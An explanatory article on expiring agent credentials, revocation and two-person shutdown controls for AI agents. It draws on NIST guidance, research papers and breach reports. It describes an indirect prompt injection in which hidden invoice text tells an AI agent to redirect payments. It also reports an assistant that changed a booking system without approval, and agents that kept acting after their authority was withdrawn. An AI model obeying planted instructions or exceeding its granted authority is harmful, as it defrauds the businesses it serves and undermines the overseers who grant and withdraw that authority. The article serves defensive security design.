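# Expiring credentials and two-person shutdown as information security controls for generative AI

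## What information security means for an AI system, and what there is to stop

Expiring credentials and two-person shutdown are information security controls that limit the harm an AI system can do after someone hijacks it or it goes wrong on its own. An expiring credential is a digital key that stops working at a set time, after which its holder needs a new one to keep access. Two-person shutdown is an emergency stop that takes effect only when two authorised people approve it.

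Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images, code and other content resembling their training data. If such a system only answers questions in a chat window, closing the service stops it. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text, are harder to stop. An agent may send email, change a database, move money or start further agents to do parts of the job. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from Australia. Without its user's approval, an AI assistant made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

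### How NIST defines the risk

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), a reference document on the risks of generative AI. A profile applies a general framework to one technology or sector, in this case NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023 to generative AI. Both documents are voluntary, and NIST is now revising the 2023 framework.

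The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from fabricated answers to environmental damage. The ninth, information security, covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. Automated tools that find and exploit software flaws make hacking, malware and phishing easier. NIST also points to a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can get in, and to attacks that damage the availability of the system or the confidentiality or integrity of its training data, code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

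For agents, the most important attack in NIST's account is indirect prompt injection. Without interacting with the AI system directly, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the system is likely to retrieve, and the model may then follow them as if they came from its user. NIST noted in 2024 that security researchers had already used this method to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

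The profile does not mention credential expiry, two-person shutdown or revocation, and it uses the word "credentials" only for the qualifications of staff. Its closest guidance is about halting systems in general. NIST advises organisations to plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, have protocols for deactivating systems when necessary, set and regularly review the criteria for deactivation, and escalate incidents that meet those criteria to whoever holds authority over risk. It does not specify how many people must agree, how quickly they must act or what happens to the system's own access rights. One suggested action instead cautions against termination, advising organisations that are reviewing vendor contracts to avoid "arbitrary or capricious termination" of critical AI services.

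AI 600-1 omits both controls because the working group behind the profile kept to four subjects (governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure) and NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile is therefore not an authority for either control.

Later documents fill part of the gap. NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in February. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also asked the public about the security of agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adaptation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most frequent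 concrete requests in filings to NIST. The list includes a profile specific to agents and "agent identity + scoped credentials", meaning credentials that open only what a task requires, but it does not include two-person shutdown.

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the trade news outlet CyberScoop, the agencies recommend that each agent have a cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials, and that a human sign off high-impact actions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentioned mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. Short-lived credentials therefore have explicit official backing, while halting is backed in general terms.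 The sign-off in the joint guidance differs from two-person shutdown, which concerns permission to stop an agent rather than permission for it to act.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read information. Integrity means that only those with permission can change it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. NIST applies availability to the AI system as a whole, and confidentiality and integrity to its code, training data and weights. That list of assets is too short for an agent, which also has access to records of the business that uses it, such as customer files, ledgers and bank details.

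Expiry and shutdown both protect confidentiality and integrity. A thief can't read or change anything with an expired token, and a halted agent makes no further changes. But neither control can reverse harm already done. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system and still lead to a disclosure that nobody can undo. For example, if an agent has already sent a customer list to a stranger, expiring its token won't get the list back.

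Both controls can reduce availability. A credential that expires in the middle of a long job can break the job, and a shutdown at the end of the month leaves suppliers unpaid. The shutdown mechanism is also a target. If one operator can stop the service alone, a thief with that operator's account can take the whole service down. Requiring a second approver means the thief needs two accounts. The two-person rule therefore protects the system's availability against misuse of the shutdown mechanism, rather than guarding against a dangerous AI system, and it does nothing to make a necessary stop happen sooner.

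### The model and the program that acts for it

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot make a payment by itself. In an agent, some of the text it returns is a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment tool followed by an amount and an account number. A separate program, which engineers call a harness, reads the request, checks it, attaches the credential, calls the bank's software and passes the bank's reply back to the model as text. OpenAI defines a harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment, and adds that it does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the machine.

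The division matters for security because the two parts fail in different ways. An attacker can change what the model requests by planting a sentence in an email, but no wording will make an expired token valid, because ordinary software checks it, either at the bank or at a gateway in front of it. OpenAI therefore calls instructions alone a weak defence, and recommends keeping long-lived credentials outside the model's context window, the text that the model can process at one time.

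In practice, the separation between the model and the credentials is often incomplete. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes keys and tokens left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and warns that an agent may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access than anyone gave it. Once a key enters the context window as plain text, the harness no longer separates it from the model, which can write it into a request like any other string.

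An operator can stop a single task, or shut down the harness and every task it is running. The company that runs the model can shut down the service, which stops the agents of every customer that depends on it. Who can take each of these steps depends on where the harness runs. If it runs on a business's own servers, the business controls the program and its credentials, and the model provider only supplies the model's output. If the provider operates the harness, the provider controls the running program, but the business still decides which data and applications the agent may reach. A business that rents its agent this way may need the provider's help to end a process, but may be able to block the agent from the business's ledger without that help.

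### Keys, switches and the people who hold them

A credential is a password, key, certificate or token that lets software use an account or service. A token is a credential for a limited use, usually with an expiry time written into it. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Fixed API keys, which programs use to access one another's services, work the same way. NIST stresses that neither a bearer token nor an API key proves the identity of the person or program presenting it.

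The issuer is the service that creates and renews credentials. A credential's lifetime, written T, is the time from issue to expiry. After T the credential automatically stops working, whether or not anybody has noticed a problem. An expiry guard enforces this by refusing any action whose credential or registered identity has expired. Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, which depends on a person or a monitoring program detecting that something is wrong.

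A kill switch lets an authorised party halt a running system in an emergency. The aim is to reach a safe state, in which the halted system causes no further harm. Dual authorisation, also called dual control or the two-person rule, means that an action takes effect only when two authorised people approve it. Its effect depends heavily on the action. If the second approver is asleep, for example, the rule stops a payment from going out, but it also stops a shutdown, so the agent keeps running.

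That produces a missed stop, a necessary shutdown that did not happen in time. The opposite error is a wrongful stop, an unnecessary shutdown, whether caused by a mistake, malice or a stolen operator account.

### An invoice agent, and why halting it takes two operations

In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays a company's suppliers finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. No attacker is involved, and every credential is valid. The vendor and the amount may also be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is outside its task because it commits the company to a contract.

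In a larger version of this system, a lead agent divides the work among nine sub-agents. Some read suppliers' emails, some match invoices against purchase orders, and some submit payments to the bank. Each of the ten agents holds its own token that expires after 60 minutes, and the issuer supplies a new one as long as the work continues. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which a token represents the whole task and is tied to the running program and the person who requested the work. The harness exchanges this task token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action.

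One morning an invoice arrives with hidden text instructing any AI system that reads it to redirect payments to a new account. At 10:20 an operator notices strange transfers and ends the lead agent's process. One of the payment sub-agents runs on another server and obtained its current token at 10:05. Unless the operator's command also reaches that server, the sub-agent can keep using its token for another 45 minutes, until it expires at 11:05. Even if all ten processes end at 10:20, an attacker who has copied that bearer token can use it until 11:05.

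Suppose instead that the operator revokes all ten tokens at 10:20 and leaves the programs running. The bank will reject new requests if it has been notified of the revocation. A transfer that it accepted at 10:19 may still go through. The sub-agents can keep working with files they have already downloaded. If the issuer has not blocked the agent, the harness can get new tokens and resume.

OpenAI writes, "Stopping execution and revoking authority are separate operations," and responders need controls for both. When a company suspects that an agent is compromised, OpenAI advises blocking new credentials, ending the affected tasks and sessions, and passing the revocation on to downstream services. Responders should then verify that earlier access and delegated work have ended. OpenAI also recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem. In the invoice case, that might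 mean cutting off the sub-agents that make payments but not those that only match documents, if the operator can tell them apart.

That last condition is not easy to meet. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that most security frameworks assume a predictable flow of control and clear boundaries of trust, and that both assumptions fail once agents delegate authority over tools to one another in a chain. Their numerical scores for sixteen frameworks deserve little weight, since they used generative AI to draw up the underlying list of threats. But their structural argument applies to the invoice agent. An operator who wants to stop it has to know that there are ten processes and ten tokens, and where each of them is.

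People hold four main views on how to make a system like this stoppable. The first is that an agent should lose its access automatically unless someone or something renews it. The second is that a shutdown should require two people, so that a single thief or mistaken employee cannot trigger it. The third is that one person should be enough, because the agent can do more harm while that person waits for a second approval. The fourth is that nobody should rely on any single switch, because each may fail or reach only part of the system.

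## The case for authority that lapses unless renewed

A kill switch is no use to an operator who is asleep, out of reach or unaware that anything is wrong. If an agent's authority runs out on a schedule, the agent loses its access without the operator doing anything, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Computer scientists have used this idea for decades. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton described it under the name "lease", a right that expires after a fixed term unless the machine holding it renews it.

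Recent work applies expiring authority to agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that every permission specify the resource, the allowed operation, any limit on value and an expiry. It also recommends that an agent handing work to another agent pass on no more authority than a person intended to grant. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, set a stricter target called zero standing privilege, under which an agent gets access only when a task needs it and loses that access when the task ends.

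Expiry protects against a hijacked or forgotten agent only if renewal requires something the agent can't supply by itself. In the invoice system, renewal continues as long as the work does, so somebody still has to act to stop the agent.

### The registered identity

An agent's registered identity and its task tokens can both expire, but the identity may last for months while the tokens last for minutes or hours. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that lists each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Adding an end date to each agent's record makes the inventory a control, because the issuer can check the record before issuing a token and refuse if the date has passed. The record then needs four states.

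| State | Does the issuer give new tokens? | How the agent leaves the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | No | The owner approves the start of work |
| Active | Yes, until the end date | The end date passes, or the owner or a monitor suspends it |
| Suspended | No | The owner renews it, or a review retires it |
| Retired | No | It doesn't; further work needs a new registration |

Suspending an agent when its end date passes makes more sense than retiring it. An owner who missed a reminder can then restore the agent in minutes, and an agent with no owner stays suspended until somebody reviews it. The issuer should also set every token to expire no later than the identity's end date. Otherwise, an agent whose registration ends at noon could collect a 60-minute token at 11:59 and work until 12:59.

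Agents that outlive their owner or project are the main reason for having an end date. Suppose the accountant who set up the invoice agent leaves in March, and the company moves to new accounting software in April. The old agent still reads suppliers' emails and can still pay them, but nobody has a reason to think about it, and no alarm goes off because nothing has gone wrong yet. Reviewing such agents by hand is hard at the scale of a modern company. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the ratio of machine identities to human ones at more than 80 to 1, so a business with 1,000 staff would have over 80,000 to go through. (The count includes service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents.)

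A register of permissions is different from a record of which agents are running. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, each agent sends a regular signal called a heartbeat. If nothing arrives for two and a half intervals, the server marks the agent unreachable, and after about 24 hours it may treat the agent as offline. The agent's next message restores its status automatically. These rules work for monitoring but would be a mistake for authority, because a suspended agent should not become active again just by sending a message, and an unreachable agent may still be using a valid token on a system the server can't observe.

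### From issue to refusal

In the invoice example, the harness requests a token from the issuer at 10:05 for one of the payment sub-agents. The issuer checks that the agent is active, that its end date is in the future and that the task is within its purpose. It then signs a token that lists the agent, the bank's payment service, the permitted action and the expiry time, 11:05.

When the sub-agent requests a payment, the bank's gateway checks the token's signature using its stored copy of the issuer's public key, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and confirms that the token covers this service and this action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for an authorization decision at every tool call instead of broad trust granted at the start. Expiry depends on these repeated checks, because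 a gateway that checks the token once and then holds a session open may keep accepting payments after the token expires at 11:05.

The harness follows a common rule and renews the token after two thirds of its lifetime, at 10:45, so that a brief fault at the issuer doesn't leave the agent without a valid token at 11:05. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer of website certificates, long advised its users to renew 90-day certificates at 60 days for the same reason. At renewal the issuer repeats its checks. If someone has suspended the agent in the meantime, the issuer refuses to renew. The old token works until 11:05, and after that the bank rejects every payment request. The operator can stop the sub-agent's payments this way without knowing which server it runs on.

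### What a forgotten token is worth to a thief

In June 2026 intruders who had broken into Klue, a business intelligence platform, used OAuth tokens to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one service have limited access to a customer's account at another. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms had confirmed they were affected. *Один забытый токен Salesforce — и хакеры разом вскрыли десяток крупнейших компаний* (Antipov, 2026) attributes intrusions at about ten large companies to one forgotten Salesforce token, and lists Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf among the victims. A token that had expired when people stopped needing it would have been useless to the intruders, unless they had also taken whatever Klue used to renew it.

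The Klue breach involved ordinary business software, but agents often rely on weaker credentials than OAuth tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also describes two large thefts of developers' credentials. In 2025, malicious versions of a software package called Nx took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using AI tools already installed there to help find them. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine and used them to publish copies of itself in its victims' packages.

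When a fixed key leaks, somebody has to cancel it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) describes an October breach that may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of OpenCode's users, who then received notices to revoke them. Any user who ignores the notice may leave a thief with a working key. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running language models on someone else's account.

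### Expiry compared with revocation

Revocation can end access sooner than expiry, but it depends on more steps. Someone has to notice the problem, the issuer has to record the revocation, and the resource has to learn of it. Website certificates give some idea of how often the first step happens. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined certificates that were still valid after the registration of the domain name had lapsed. Nobody ever revoked 96% of them. Revoking the others cut their remaining validity by a median of 82 days, or 92%. An AI agent's access is likewise unlikely to be revoked if no one remembers the agent.

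The last step, notifying the resource, involves a choice between slower revocation and dependence on the network. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the options. A resource can check every token with the issuer, which makes revocation quick but adds a network call to each action. If it also checks every parent token in a chain of delegation, the added time grows with the length of the chain. Alternatively, the issuer can make every token expire after about five minutes and refuse to refresh revoked ones. *Vouchsafe* (2026) notes that a resource that checks tokens offline needs either short token lifetimes or a supply of revocation notices, because an old token otherwise stays usable.

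Attackers can also abuse revocation. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for the tokens that applications use to obtain new access tokens, requires proof of possession to revoke by token. An earlier version accepted an identifier that could appear in logs and database dumps, so anyone who read one could end the user's session. The same flaw in an agent's revocation system would let an attacker stop the agent without an operator account.

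Expiry shifts the dependence on the network from the resource to the agent. The resource needs only the issuer's public key and a clock to check a credential, but the agent has to reach the issuer to renew it. If the network fails, a system relying on expiry will eventually shut out legitimate agents, while one relying on revocation notices may keep admitting someone with a stolen credential. Which failure is worse depends on the agent's work. For an agent that can empty a bank account, a missed hour of payments is usually the smaller loss, but a hospital might reasonably decide that losing its scheduling agent is worse than the risk of misuse.

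Caching can keep a token working after it has been revoked or has expired. If the bank's gateway stores the answer "valid" for five minutes to save network calls, a token that the operator revokes at 10:20 can work until 10:25. The gateway can also accept an expired token if it keeps a cached approval past 11:05, so no cached approval should last longer than the token behind it. Where a company uses both methods, access ends either at the expiry time plus any clock error, or at the revocation time plus the delivery delay and the time the gateway keeps using its cached answer, whichever comes first.

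Clock error matters more as token lifetimes get shorter. A gateway clock that runs two minutes slow will accept a 60-minute token for 62 minutes and a five-minute token for seven. If the clock runs two minutes fast, it will reject the five-minute token after three minutes. With renewal after two thirds of the lifetime, the replacement arrives at three minutes and 20 seconds, so a healthy agent loses access for 20 seconds in every cycle. Errors that large shouldn't occur on a maintained system. Deochake (2026) notes in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* that an ordinary uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, and that standard network synchronisation keeps the error below a tenth of a second.

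### How long access lasts after a refusal

If tokens renew only as they expire and the issuer starts refusing renewals at a random moment, a token is equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime T. It therefore stays valid for another T/2 on average and T at most, or 30 minutes and an hour for a 60-minute token.

The operator of a group of agents has to wait for the last token to expire. Assume that the n = 9 sub-agents in the invoice system got their tokens at independent times, and that each token lasts T = 60 minutes. The chance that a given token has expired within x minutes of the refusal is x/T, so the chance that all n have expired is (x/T)^n. After 30 minutes that is (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512. The average wait for the last token is nT/(n + 1), or 54 minutes. If the harness renewed all nine tokens together, they would expire together and the average wait would fall to 30 minutes, but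 the issuer would receive every request at once.

Early renewal lengthens the wait for access to lapse. A token with lifetime T that renews after two thirds of its life always has at least T/3 left, so its remaining life at a random moment is between T/3 and T, and averages 2T/3. It also means that if the issuer fails, no agent loses access for at least T/3.

| | T = 60 minutes | T = 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
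| Average remaining life, renewing at expiry | 30 min | 2 min 30 s |
| Average wait for the last of nine, renewing at expiry | 54 min | 4 min 30 s |
| Average remaining life, renewing after two thirds | 40 min | 3 min 20 s |
| Average wait for the last of nine, renewing after two thirds | 56 min | 4 min 40 s |
| Longest possible remaining life | 60 min | 5 min |
| Issuer outage that every agent survives, renewing after two thirds | 20 min | 100 s |

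Shorter token lifetimes therefore improve safety but make the system more vulnerable to issuer failures. An engineer who gets an alert has a fair chance of restarting a failed issuer within 20 minutes, but almost no chance of doing it in 100 seconds. Shorter lifetimes also increase the issuer's load, since ten agents with five-minute tokens send it 180 renewal requests an hour instead of 15.

A much larger outage happened on 6 December 2018, when about 32 million people in the United Kingdom lost mobile data on O2's network, including customers of smaller companies that use it. Full service returned only the next morning. SoftBank in Japan lost service for more than four hours on the same day. Ericsson, which had supplied core network equipment to both companies, said the main cause was an expired certificate in the equipment's software. Nobody had replaced the certificate before it expired,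 and no attacker was involved.

The O2 outage is also an argument for renewing more often. When a certificate lasts for years, people can forget how to replace it, and a fault in the renewal process stays hidden until it causes an outage. Renewing tokens hourly runs the process dozens of times a day, so such faults tend to show up in testing. Frequent renewal deals with forgotten renewals, but it does not help when the issuer fails, because every agent then loses access within the hour. A company can reduce that risk by running a second issuer in another location and giving longer-lasting tokens to agents that only read documents than to agents that make payments.

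### Limits on use and on task

A program can do more in an hour than a clerk can, so a credential that expires after an hour restricts it less. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures exposure as the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. In its simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per unit of time. A credential with a lifetime of 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations after revocation, and immediate revocation with a network delay of five units allowed 500. A credential that stopped working after 50 uses allowed 50, however fast the agent ran. These figures follow directly from the inputs (100 × 60 and 100 × 5), so they illustrate the formula but provide little evidence about real systems. Limiting the number of uses is still useful for fast agents, though 50 may be far too many if each use is a bank transfer. A payment token would also need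 a limit on total value.

Authority can also end with the task that justified it. If a sub-agent finishes matching an invoice in four minutes, its 60-minute token remains valid for another 56 minutes after the agent has stopped needing it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor designed to remove this unneeded access for coding agents. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change into another. PORTICO grants access to the second file when the agent needs it and withdraws that access once the tests pass. The agent may still have the file's name in its context, but the monitor rejects any attempt to use the old permission.

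Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while the comparison system allowed all ten. In a separate test of six forbidden writes, PORTICO blocked all six and the comparison system carried them all out. The tests were small and controlled, and they assume that someone has written down what each task requires and that every tool call passes through the monitor. Under those conditions, they are good evidence that withdrawal made the difference, because the two systems did not differ in any other way.

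### Agents that renew their own tokens

The hidden text in the supplier's invoice changes the model's requests but doesn't interrupt its work, so the harness keeps renewing the tokens and they never lapse. Short lifetimes still limit what a thief can do with a copied token, but they don't stop a hijacked agent that can still get new tokens from the issuer.

If a person had to approve every renewal, ten agents with 60-minute tokens would send that person 15 requests an hour, day and night, and most people would soon approve them without looking. It is more practical for the owner to renew the registered identity, perhaps once a month, while software renews the task tokens only if a monitor outside the agent detects nothing wrong. A forgotten agent then stops within a month. A hijacked agent stops when the monitor detects the problem, so protection against hijacking depends on how well the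 monitor works.

The agent must not be able to satisfy the renewal rule alone, whatever that rule is. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, is meant to ensure this. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the model and anything it starts can't read them. A named person signs a "mandate" that lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry. The person signs with a passkey, the kind of device-held key people use to log in to websites. Before each signature with the agent's keys, the authenticator checks that the mandate is still in force and covers the request. The service then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key, so a copied token is useless without the hardware.

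Under this design a hijacked model can't extend its own mandate, but Ganesan acknowledges that it can still misuse any service the mandate permits until the mandate expires. Malicious software on the same machine could also try to get the authenticator to sign for it, and the check against that is weaker on some operating systems. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of how well the design works. Adoption may also be slow, because many services don't support delegated authority. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a working draft, notes that no standard lets an agent use a credential at such a service without seeing the credential itself.

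### Sub-agents that outlast their parent

When the operator ended the lead agent's process at 10:20, the payment sub-agent on another server kept its token until 11:05. Several designs limit a child credential to its parent's lifetime, which is meant to prevent this. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) makes the limit a protocol rule, and *AIP* (2026) rejects any delegated token set to expire later than its parent. The limit would change little in the invoice case. If the lead agent's token ran from 10:00 to 11:00, the sub-agent would lose access at 11:00 instead of 11:05.

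Ending the parent early has to end the child early too. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a central program that creates every sub-agent and holds the signing keys, so that revoking a parent cancels everything beneath it. This works for the agents that program controls, but revocation is less reliable across companies. The IETF draft notes that the existing standard for exchanging one token for another records the chain of delegation but doesn't enforce it. A compromised intermediary can combine tokens from two unrelated chains and obtain a validly signed record of a delegation that never took place.

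Deochake's design makes a sub-agent's access depend on its parent's continued operation. The parent signs a heartbeat every few seconds, and the sub-agent must include a recent one in each request to a resource. The resource checks the heartbeat's age with a local clock and its signature with a stored public key. If the parent stops, access ends within the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, the limit is 40 seconds before any clock error, and Deochake measured 39.2. A resource clock running 30 seconds slow extended the period to 70 seconds.

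Deochake also tested the design with five working agents based on GPT-4o-mini. After the lead agent stopped, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before their tokens expired. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls over 11.9 seconds, then none. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It kept trying, but the resource rejected all ten attempts. GPT-4o-mini was an old model by late 2026, but that hardly affects the result because the check takes place outside the model.

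The drawback is a new way to lose access by accident. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, resources wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, and sending heartbeats by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. Those figures apply to scattered losses. If the parent loses its connection altogether, every sub-agent loses access within 40 seconds, and at the resource the fault looks the same as a deliberate stop. The design also needs a separate way to stop a hijacked parent, which will keep sending valid heartbeats as long as it runs.

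### Actions that outlast the authority behind them

A token controls whether a service accepts a request, but it may have no effect on the request after that. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown in which the controller receives confirmation of cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. All three signals are accurate, but a remote worker still acts on a message from the agent that a queue elsewhere had already accepted. In the invoice system, the equivalent is a transfer that the bank accepted at 10:19 and scheduled for 15:00.

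The remedy is to check authority again when an action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's limits are lowered. Each change of authority gets a new version number, and the gateway rejects the order because it carries the old one. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

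*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested COMMITGATE, a check on authority, with coding agents that fixed bugs and published the results. In twelve runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system before the agent published. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all twelve. With COMMITGATE, it published none, and in eleven of the runs the agents then published to a test system they had separate permission to use. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

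The same work shows why this check belongs in the service. Santos-Grueiro told five models the authorisation rule in their instructions, then changed the permissions during the task. When the models were not told of the change, all five usually finished the job without valid authority, even when they could have checked their permissions. Timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two.

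A business can't add a check inside somebody else's service. Zhu and Wang's protocol requires every service involved to block new actions under the old authority and account for those it has already accepted. If any service can't show that it has done both, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate, however long the business waits. Their implementation passed all 17 of its test cases, though none involved a real outside provider. The agent's token will expire almost four hours before the transfer scheduled for 15:00, but the payment will still go out unless the bank checks again or someone cancels it.

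## The case for requiring two people to shut a system down

Expiry ends an agent's access one token at a time and can take most of an hour. An operator who wants to halt a whole service at once needs a kill switch, and a switch with that much reach attracts attackers. Suppose the company that makes the invoice agent runs it for 4,000 businesses and can shut it off for all of them from one control panel. An extortionist who steals one operator's login could then prevent all those businesses from paying their suppliers on the last day of the month. The attack would need no malware or software flaw, because the switch would be working as designed.

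Supporters of a two-person rule therefore regard halting a service that many people depend on as a dangerous action in itself.

### A protective control in an attacker's hands

The closest real example involves office devices rather than AI. Many companies manage their staff's devices through Microsoft Intune, which lets an administrator remotely erase a device that is lost or stolen. In March 2026 attackers used that feature against Stryker, a maker of medical equipment. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the preliminary analysis. The attackers took over administrator accounts, created new "Global Administrator" accounts and sent wipe commands to many devices within a short time. Nobody found malware on the affected systems.

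One compromised administrator account is enough to start a mass wipe, according to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*. Microsoft's remedy, multi-admin approval, blocks the command until a second administrator has reviewed it. AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended this kind of approval for high-impact actions a week after the Stryker attack.

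Like a device wipe, a shutdown command for an AI service is a protective measure that takes effect everywhere at once. A shutdown is usually easier to undo, since operators can restart a halted service but can't recover files that nobody backed up. The lesson from Stryker is therefore somewhat weaker for shutdowns.

The attacker may also be an employee. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, recounts the case of Terry Childs, the only administrator who held the keys to San Francisco's city network. In 2008 Childs locked the city out for weeks. He refused to give up the keys even in jail, but eventually handed them to the mayor. With a second key holder, the city would not have depended on his cooperation.

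Requiring a second person can also catch honest mistakes. An operator who means to stop a test system may select the live one, and a colleague who has to read the request may notice the error.

Requiring two people may also make companies more willing to build a switch that reaches every agent. Executives and customers have reason to fear a switch that one tired or angry employee can use, and a company that fears its own switch may limit it to a few servers or never test it. This argument is a guess about how companies behave, though a reasonable one.

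### From bank vaults to launch keys and computers

US Minuteman missile crews follow a two-person rule. Two officers in a launch centre check a launch order against a code kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same before the missiles fire.

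The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found on two-person control dates from 1962, but banks and shippers had the idea much earlier. Pedersen traces it back at least to 1855, when a British railway carried gold in safes with two locks and kept the two keys in different towns during the journey. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. By 1914 opening a safe deposit box required both the customer's key and the company's.

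The bankers worried mainly about liability. If a customer claimed that jewels had vanished from a box, the company wanted to be able to show that no employee could have opened it alone. An operator who orders a costly shutdown gets similar protection from a record that a colleague agreed.

Computer scientists have studied the two-person rule since at least 1987, when Clark and Wilson published work on separating duties. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh later built a system called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"). Two administrators make the same change independently, and the system keeps it only if the results match. When test users were asked to plant a back door, each did it differently, so ISE-T detected every attempt. Amazon's cloud service now lets customers require a set number of approvals from a named team before a protected operation runs.

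In most of these cases, doing nothing is safe. If the second missile officer or banker doesn't turn up, the missile stays in its silo and the gold stays in the vault. But an AI agent that needs two people to stop it keeps running until the second one responds. The history therefore supports a two-person rule only where stopping the agent wrongly would do more harm than stopping it late, which is more likely for a hospital's agent than for one that handles a single company's invoices.

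### The NIST control and its warning about emergencies

The main official text on the two-person rule is control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. To reduce the risk from insiders, NIST calls on organisations to enforce dual authorisation for the "privileged commands" and other actions they select. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. The control doesn't list shutdown or any other specific command that needs two people.

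In the 2013 edition of its guidance, NIST wrote that organisations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms when immediate responses are necessary" for public and environmental safety. In the 2020 edition, NIST instead asks organisations to consider the risk of using dual authorisation in those situations. A company following the older wording could not have required two people for an emergency stop of an AI system that controls a chemical plant, but the current wording allows this if the company has weighed the danger of delay.

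The 2013 edition also left AC-3(2) out of its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so even the operator of a high-impact system had to choose to add it.

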